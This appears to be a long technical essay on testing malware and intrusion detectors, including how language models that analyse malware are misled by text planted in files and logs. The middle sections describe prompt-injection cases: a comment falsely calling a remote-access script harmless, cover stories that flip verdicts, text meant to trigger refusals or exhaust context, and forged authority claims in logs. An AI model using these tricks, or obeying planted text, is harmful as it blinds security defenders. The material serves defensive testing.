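A detector's score on the files it accepts means little without the share it rejects, since it can reach a perfect score by accepting only the easiest files. McFadden and colleagues sensibly let the ordinary detectors reject as many apps as DRMD did on average. A tester should also count the rejected files that had correct verdicts, including the harmless ones that F1 leaves out, because each one takes up an analyst's time.

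Some of the labelling budget should go to a random sample of accepted files, because analysts who examine only rejected files and alerts learn nothing about malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. If 10% of apps are malicious and the detector misses half of them, a random sample of 200 apps classified as harmless would contain about ten malicious ones, enough to reveal the failure. If only 100 in a million network flows are attacks and the detector misses half, about 50 attacks would be spread among nearly a million accepted flows, and a sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none. Network operators would do better to launch known attacks on their own systems at intervals and check whether the detector still raises an alert, although this tests only the attacks they think to launch.

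## Language models that analyse malware and the text planted to mislead them

Drift alarms, rejection and retraining all depend on people who can work out what a suspicious file does. Large language models now do some of that work. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites VirusTotal, which uses a language model to summarise code in plain language, and Microsoft, whose Copilot helps security teams judge files.

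A language model needs text, so other software must first extract it from the file. That software may collect readable strings, the names of the system functions the program calls, and a decompiler's approximate reconstruction of the source code. Or it may run the file in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and record which files, settings and network connections the program touches. The model receives this material with a question and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Analysts also question a model as they work, and Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* shows how to connect a model to the decompilers analysts usually use.

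A language model doesn't always cope better with new malware than an ordinary classifier, although having learned about software from a vast range of text, not just labelled malware, might help it. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) summarises *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged decompiled Windows programs. Gemini classified 80.1% of them correctly, against 98.5% for XGBoost. Its accuracy on samples from 2025 was only 64.2%.

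### Trident and a year of new malware

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Trident* by giving a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, reports of what programs did in a sandbox. They used 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless Windows programs, training on those seen up to September 2019 and testing on those from the following 12 months.

On a sample of 1,000 reports, Gemini alone caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. It flagged one of these partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. The team therefore had Gemini turn each reason for suspicion into a small search rule that software could run on any report. The proxy rule matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, so the team discarded it. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 matched no harmless program in the training data and passed the team's other checks.

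The team then grouped rules that describe the same behaviour. A program that matches no group counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six counts as malicious. Gemini classifies those in between. Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini and a set of decision trees that use static features, and it runs Gemini only when the other two disagree.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
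|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone (sample of 1,000) | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Decision trees | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Gemini alone would raise about 88,000 false alerts per million harmless files, and Trident about 300. Trident also matched the retrained trees without new labels. The rules helped most late in the year, as measured by the share of malware each method missed.

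| Malware | Month | Decision trees | Rules with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the training data | October 2019 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Families in the training data | September 2020 | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| New families | October 2019 | 50.3% | 24.1% |
| New families | September 2020 | 27.0% | 16.8% |

Saul and colleagues attribute this to how malware changes. A malware author can easily alter a file's size or structure, but finding a new way to survive a restart takes more work, so new families often share behaviour with old ones. The rules mostly missed malware that had crashed or detected the sandbox, leaving a nearly empty report. The decision trees could still examine those files.

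The test's one serious weakness is that Gemini's training data run to January 2025, after all the test malware appeared, which breaks the first rule of time-ordered testing. To check whether Gemini had memorised the samples, the team wrote new rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026 and tried them on another 589. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before.

That is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence about drift, because the rules and the test files came from the same year. When Gemini wrote rules from 2019 malware, its training data may already have covered the techniques that became common in 2020. A company using it today would have no such information about future malware. The team also had no harmless programs from 2026, so it could not measure false positives on current software.

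### The question and the file in one stream

The operator's question and the attacker's file reach the model as one stream of text. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. ESET's *GuardBreaker* attributes it to an architectural weakness in today's language models, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

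The evasion attacks described earlier change a sample's numeric features until it crosses the model's decision boundary, and a tester can limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε. Planted text needs no gradient or surrogate model, and ε has no obvious equivalent for a sentence. A short sentence may change the verdict when a page of text does not. A tester therefore can't search every change up to a given size, and a robustness certificate based on distance has no natural region to cover.

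Planting text is also less likely to stop an attack from working. Changing a packet's size can break an attack, and adding code to an app can stop it from building, but a comment in a script has no effect when the script runs. The text can still affect other detectors. When Choi and colleagues added an unused section of text to 50 malicious programs, Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 it had previously caught, probably because the files' structure had changed.

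### Planted text in real malware

Malware authors already plant text to mislead the language models that analyse their code. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos found them with CAIRN, a toolkit for tracking malware that involves AI, presented in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026).

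The earliest family is a simple script that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment addressed to AI systems that falsely describes the script as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. This copying fits real attackers' preference for simple tactics. More recent samples are more elaborate, and some target particular language models.

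In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so an attacker gains even from a trick that usually fails, unless the text itself exposes the file as malicious.

Some attackers plant text to stop the analysis rather than change the verdict. ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request that language models are trained to refuse, and a model that refused might never get to the malicious code below. Another file, in a public software package, repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can take in. Neither case shows whether the tactic worked.

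A tester should therefore count refusals and incomplete analyses separately, and an operator has to decide how to handle those files. In Saul and colleagues' sample, Gemini returned an error on 0.6% of the malware because of its content policy. Counting those errors as malicious verdicts raised the detection rate from 96.2% to 96.8%. Treating such files as harmless would let an attacker evade detection by causing a refusal.

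### How to test a model against planted text

A sound test compares each malicious file with a copy that differs only in the planted text. Without the unaltered copy, a tester can't tell whether the text misled the model or the model would have missed the file anyway. Before Choi and colleagues planted any text, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 35 of their 50 malicious programs as malicious.

Pairing also makes small experiments more informative. The same team tested a prompt that warned Gemini to distrust claims in a file. With the warning, Gemini stopped judging 14 files harmless and did not start judging any others harmless. If the warning had no effect, each of those 14 verdicts would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of all 14 changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 1 in 8,000.

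Each file also needs to be tested several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Talos's 35% could mean that every file has a 35% chance of misleading the model on each run. An operator who ran three independent analyses and flagged a file if any of them called it malicious would then miss about 4% of these files (0.35³). But the 35% could also mean that about a third of the files mislead the model every time and the rest never do, in which case extra runs would not help. Extra runs would also add false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 8.8% per run, three independent runs would flag 24% of harmless files.

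A test of whether planted text misleads a model should cover several models, since a result on one may not hold for another. It should also plant the same text in harmless files, because a defence that makes a model flag every file as malicious will score well if tested only on malware. The attacker should know the defence and be able to rewrite the text in response. None of the three studies below meets all these conditions, but together they meet most of them.

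### Stories work better than commands

Choi and colleagues tested planted text on the 35 programs that Gemini had flagged as malicious. Direct commands telling Gemini to ignore its instructions changed none of the verdicts to harmless. A cover story that presented the program as a legitimate security tool and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious functions changed 30. A vaguer story that claimed good intentions without explaining those functions changed 14.

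| Model | Called harmless | Called suspicious or unknown | Still called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The middle column probably overstates the effect on the last two models. The 35 programs are the ones that Gemini caught, and the other models may have called some of them merely suspicious even without the story. GPT-5.5 Pro called nine programs in the experiment suspicious both with and without the story. Still, a downgrade helps the attacker if analysts start with the files marked malicious.

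The planted story has to fit the program to mislead the model. On 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which looked like botnet software for small devices, a similar story caused Gemini to miss 16 and hardly affected the other two models.

With the warning prompt, Gemini judged 15 of the 35 files harmless, down from 29 without it. An earlier run without the warning gave 30, so the result was fairly stable, although each experiment analysed each file only once. The improvement is more convincing because the prompt was not written with cover stories in mind. But the attacker didn't know about the prompt, and the team tested no harmless programs, so the warning may also increase false alarms.

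An attacker who adapts the planted text could mislead models more successfully. The team had already rewritten its story once, after some models recognised an earlier version as an excuse aimed at analysts. A different paper with the same short title, *ALIBI* (2026), includes this kind of adaptation in its test of models that look for flaws in source code. It uses a second language model to write misleading comments and then refine them.

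### Planted text in security logs

Outsiders can write some of the text in a network detector's logs, including web addresses, attempted user names and browser names, even though they can't edit the features the detector computes. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what happens when a language model analyses such logs.

Each of the 48 conditions used 120 malicious and 80 harmless generated log entries, with text planted in the malicious ones. The model, gpt-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text was a direct command, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log system's own formatting, or a command made to look encoded. The table gives the average success rate across all four kinds of planted text and all three tasks, then the rate for the kind that worked best on each task.

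| Defence | Average | Best text, labels | Best text, summaries | Best text, recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Logs marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked, with suspect phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked, with answers limited to set options | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang call the last defence the strongest because attacks had the lowest average success rate against it. That average includes direct commands and encoded-looking text, which almost always failed and which an attacker who knows the defence would not use. Against the planted text that was most effective at changing labels, marking the logs alone worked about twice as well as marking them and also limiting the answers.

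Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because the model could leave out the attack without calling the entry harmless. A monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

All 48 conditions altered the malicious entries, so the experiment lacks a direct baseline. The planted texts that failed to mislead the model partly make up for this. When the text looked encoded, the model labelled none of the 120 malicious entries harmless, so the 68% it labelled harmless when the text falsely claimed authority is very likely due to those claims. But the logs were synthetic and gpt-4o-mini is a small, older model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

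### Harmless files that carry the same text

Basciano and colleagues planted 14 texts in both malware and harmless files. They tested decision models, a new type of model that takes text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer rather than generating text. Before the model received the input, their software removed special characters and flagged text addressed to an analyst.

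When the model was asked whether a program was malicious, the planted text moved its answer towards harmless for 70.5% of the malware. It moved only 11.05% of the answers to narrower questions, such as whether the program injects code into another process. A narrower question ties the answer to particular evidence, so a general claim that the program is harmless has less influence. But the full method asks 32 such questions, so at that rate three or four answers per file would still move.

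The team's third approach trains a classifier on the model's internal representation of the file. It was by far the most accurate of the three on ordinary files, but planted text claiming that the file was harmless cut its detection rate from 88% to 72%. It also flagged 23.26% of the harmless files that carried the text, although the team had set its threshold to allow about 1% false positives. The text seems to have made both malware and harmless files harder to classify, since simply making files look safer would have reduced the false positives. A test on malware alone would not have revealed the effect on harmless files.

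### Flagging the text and treating it as evidence

The first of Talos's two recommendations to defenders is to search for the planted text, which has to be in plain language for the model to use it. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, recommends treating commands addressed to analysis systems as a sign of malware. This takes little effort and should catch copied comments like the one in the nine scripts. However, direct commands never produced a harmless verdict in Choi and colleagues' experiment and seldom worked in Pandey and Bhujang's. A search for commands would also miss a cover story, which contains none and reads much like real security software's description of itself.

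Checking whether the story is true is more useful. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having ordinary software verify the file's digital signature and report to the model whether each claim is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. This would replace the model's judgement of the story with a fact that the attacker can't easily forge.

Talos also advises treating everything in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. The warning prompt and the marked logs show that telling the model to do this isn't enough, but operators can limit what the model decides. Trident's rules run as ordinary code, so instructions planted in a file don't affect them, and Gemini's verdict is used only when the rules and the decision trees disagree. An attacker could still get text to Gemini through the file names and commands in a behaviour report, but misleading Gemini would not be enough if the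 rules and the decision trees both classified the file as malicious.

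## Tests and failures of commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors rarely publish their models, so customers may hear of a weakness only when an outsider finds it. In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning.

### A bias towards one computer game

Cylance's model relied heavily on the text inside a file to score it, and treated features of one popular computer game as very strong evidence that a file was safe. When a malicious file shared enough of those features, they outweighed the signs of malware. SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's own programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of approved programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

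Skylight reported, in a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The top-ten result is more embarrassing, since any antivirus product should catch the month's best-known malware. The larger sample is better evidence of how widely the method worked. If that sample was random, the margin of error is only about three percentage points.

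Cylance accepted that the weakness was real but objected to the researchers' phrase "universal bypass". The objection was fair, because the method failed on a tenth of samples. Skylight had published its report without warning Cylance, which Loeb (2019) complained about in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, but the researchers withheld the game's name to give the company time to respond. Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the report, and customers received it automatically, according to a note by Spring for the CERT Coordination Center, which keeps public records of software flaws. The speed is impressive, but a patch for one game doesn't rule out other harmless programs having the same effect.

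An ordinary test set would not have exposed the flaw, because ordinary malware does not normally resemble a computer game. A paired test like the one for planted text could have exposed it if the tester had added material from harmless programs to copies of the malicious files. Combining each of 100 malicious files with material from each of 100 popular harmless programs would require 10,000 scans, which a vendor can easily automate.

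The number of harmless programs matters more than the number of malicious ones. If only one program in the 100 has this effect, a tester who picks ten at random has a 10% chance of including it. Cylance could have done much better than chance by starting with the programs on its own approved list.

### MITRE's simulated intrusions

Few customers could run such a test themselves, and many rely on outside testers. The best-known test is ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme run by the American non-profit MITRE. Its yearly Enterprise round covers endpoint detection and response products, which monitor an organisation's computers for signs of an intruder and help staff react.

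MITRE reproduces the known methods of real hacking groups on a network it has built. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) describes the two scenarios for 2025. One imitated a criminal group that deceives employees, abuses their accounts and breaks into cloud systems. The other imitated Chinese-aligned spies who misuse legitimate programs and write their own malware. Vendors know which techniques might come up but not which ones MITRE will use, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

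MITRE records which of the intruder's steps each product detected and how well it identified them. A "technique-level" detection identifies the method, such as copying passwords from memory, while a weaker one only marks the activity as suspicious.

MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran the 2024 round, also tested for false positives that year by adding harmless background activity, and it began recording how many alerts each product raised. For 2025, MITRE gave more weight to alerts that are accurate and give analysts enough context to act.

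Still, an exercise this small can't show that a product's false-positive rate is low enough for a busy network. A product that raised no alerts on 100 harmless actions could have a true rate of about 3%, because a product with that rate would pass such a test one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alert.

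Settings also affect the scores. In past rounds, a vendor whose product missed a step could change its configuration and try again, and MITRE marked any detection obtained this way. Palo Alto Networks (2025) stressed that it had detected 100% of techniques in two rounds "without delays or configuration changes". A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek distrusts all claims of 100% and says that vendors who make them probably show only the flattering part of their results, switch on settings that no real customer could tolerate, or treat the exercise as a contest. MITRE publishes no ranking, and it advertised the 2026 round as having "no vendor-controlled results".

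### Why three large vendors withdrew

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, explained that Microsoft wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave much the same reason. The number of participants fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

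Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part takes a lot of staff time, and that his team tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far. MITRE had also stopped holding the forum where it discussed the test's aims with vendors. A product manager at ManageEngine, another security company, pointed to the counting of alerts and the addition of cloud systems, which both make a good score harder to get. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said large sums were spent on publicity instead of better security.

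These explanations are compatible, and none of them shows that the absent products would have done badly. But a voluntary test is less useful when vendors can leave as it gets harder. Buyers can't compare the 11 tested products with the three absent ones, which many buyers already use. Clancy also warns against comparing results from different years because the simulated attacks change.

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom joined PIVOT, a new testing programme run by the British company SE Labs. Its testers imitate known attack groups from the start of an attack to the end. They distinguish products that stop the intruder before serious harm from those that raise an alert while the intruder carries on. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester check the evidence, and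 SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

Neither programme does much to test resistance to evasion aimed at the model. The simulated intruders hide as the original groups did, for example by using legitimate programs. That is a fair test against most present attackers, who rely on simple tricks in the industry cases that Apruzzese and colleagues collected. But the simulated intruders do not study one product's model and alter malware until the model rates it as less suspicious. A product with Cylance's bias, which can let through nine malicious files in ten, could still have detected every step of a MITRE exercise, because none of the groups' malware would have looked like the game.

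### Red teams inside an organisation

An outside test also leaves out the customer's own staff and network. A red team tests both by attacking the organisation with management's permission, usually without warning the analysts on duty.

In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of two such exercises, which it had run at the same time with similar methods. The table draws on The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

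| | Organisation A (government services) | Organisation B (water supply) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the first malicious files | None | Analysts isolated each computer within 2 to 20 minutes |
| How the red team continued | From four computers it had taken over | From a computer on which insiders ran its software for it |
| Outcome | Control of the whole Windows network, plus business systems and cloud accounts | The same, but no entry to the water control systems |

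At least one of Organisation A's detection tools raised a genuine alert about a server that the red team had attacked, but staff couldn't find out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as false. They missed the other genuine alerts among thousands of false ones from normal business activity, many of which had a higher severity rating. A higher detection rate would not have solved this base-rate problem.

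CISA attributed the difference between the two outcomes to people and procedures. That seems right for the first stage of the attack, which Organisation B handled well. But once the red team had a foothold, it found unprotected passwords there too and gained control of the network.

The exercises were not meant to test machine learning, and most red-team exercises would test it poorly. The team got into Organisation A through default passwords on a web application, and an attacker with a route like that has no reason to spend weeks trying to fool a classifier. An organisation that wants to know whether its model resists evasion has to ask for that specifically and give the testers a copy of the detector.

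### Replacing a model safely

Vendors and security teams often update their models, and each update can introduce a failure that the old model didn't have. They can check for such failures at three points before the new version runs on every computer.

An organisation can start by replaying recordings of past attacks to check that the new model still detects them. The recordings should contain the original packets or files, because a new model may need features that nobody computed at the time. If an attack was also in the training data, detecting it shows only that the model memorised it. The recordings include only attacks that somebody noticed, so replaying them can't reveal attacks of a kind that the organisation has always missed.

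The new model can then run beside the old one on live traffic, with only the old model's alerts reaching the analysts. This is the best way to find out how many alerts the new model would raise on the organisation's own network, and the team needs to label only the cases where the two models' outputs differ.

On the network with a million flows a day, the old model raises 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are real attacks. Suppose the new model drops 6,000 of those alerts and adds none, and analysts find three real attacks in a random sample of 300 dropped alerts. At that rate, the 6,000 contain about 60 real attacks, so the new model would miss more than half of what the old one caught. Three is a small number to extrapolate from, and the true figure could be as low as a dozen, but even a dozen should stop the release until someone has examined more of the dropped alerts.

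Running a new model silently alongside the current one doesn't reveal attacks that both miss, because the models don't disagree about them. The trial also doesn't show how well the new model would withstand probing, since attackers can't react to a model that doesn't block anything.

The last precaution is a staged release, in which a small share of computers gets the update first and the team can return them to the old version (a rollback). In July 2024, CrowdStrike did not take this precaution and sent a faulty update for its detector to customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

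The faulty file held detection settings, not a new machine-learning model, but the lesson about release also applies to model updates. So does the need for a rollback that works even when the detector has failed. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started, before they could fetch the corrected file, and people had to repair them by hand.

Staged release is good at catching crashes and floods of false alerts, which show up within hours, but much worse at revealing missed attacks. If the first 1% of computers would normally receive one attack a month between them, a week without alerts is almost no evidence that the detector is still catching attacks.

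### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

No official text requires vendors in general to run these tests. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2) is a voluntary reference. Vendors can use its categories to state exactly what a test covered, such as black-box evasion. But the taxonomy sets no pass mark, so a buyer learns very little from the claim "tested against the NIST taxonomy" without the results.

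Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it for as long as the system is in use, but the article gives no numbers. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoning and evasion. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, a problem close to self-poisoning.

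Most intrusion detectors fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply and important digital networks, but under recital 55, components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A product that only looks for intruders in a waterworks would therefore normally not be covered, whereas an AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents could be. It is less clear whether a single model that does both jobs is exempt, so its provider could not safely rely on the exemption.

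The Act originally applied Article 15 to the uses on this list from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start date to 2 December 2027.

### How often to repeat the tests

Commercial detectors and the attacks against them change too quickly for annual testing. Cylance changed its product within three days of Skylight's report, so the published success rates were soon out of date. A harmful update can make a good test result obsolete just as quickly.

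Attackers have sped up as well. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), concerns software that lets AI models carry out much of an attack on their own. Security professionals designed these tools to test defences, and criminals now combine them with cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages the agency sees over unaided human attackers: the tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. The agency stresses that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

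If the weaknesses are old, testers can start with recordings of old intrusions instead of inventing a new kind of attack. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but the agency warns that later versions may be designed for stealth. Testers should therefore run the same attack again with long pauses between its steps, to check whether the detector relies on the attack's speed.

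Tests should measure how quickly an attack is detected and answered, because AI-assisted attacks can be fast. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given very basic instructions, found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. An alert that sat in a queue until the next morning would come too late to stop such an attack. Organisation B's response time of 2 to 20 minutes would have been fast enough if its detector had raised the alert early in the attack.

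A test that makes each attempt once and reports an average detection rate does not show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts, and an automated attacker makes 50 attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same attacker would set off about 47 alerts, so the outcome depends on whether anyone acts on the first few. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a tool that learns from failure will drop what the defender blocks and try something else.

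Analysts also told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes malware families harder to track. If that continues, fewer of the attacks detectors face will resemble their training samples, and tests that split the data randomly will overstate their accuracy even more than they do now. Vendors would need to repeat time-ordered tests on the newest malware every few weeks instead of relying on a yearly benchmark.

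Attackers' abilities are still growing. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on their own in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a route for the models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

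None of this establishes a single correct interval between tests, so it makes more sense to run most tests in response to events and to run those that need few resources continuously.

| When | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, its features or its threshold change | Replay of past incidents, and the paired test with harmless material |
| The organisation adopts new software or moves a service | A count of false alerts on current traffic |
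| A drift alarm sounds | Labelling of a random sample of recent items |
| Attackers adopt a new tool | The tool's methods at full speed, then slowed down |
| Every week, whatever happens | A few known attacks, launched safely on the live network |
| Every year or after a major reorganisation | A full red-team exercise, including the analysts' response |

The weekly test limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. If a detector stops working at a random time, a yearly test reveals the failure six months later on average, and a weekly test three or four days later. The team should change some of the attacks each time to expose a wider range of failures.
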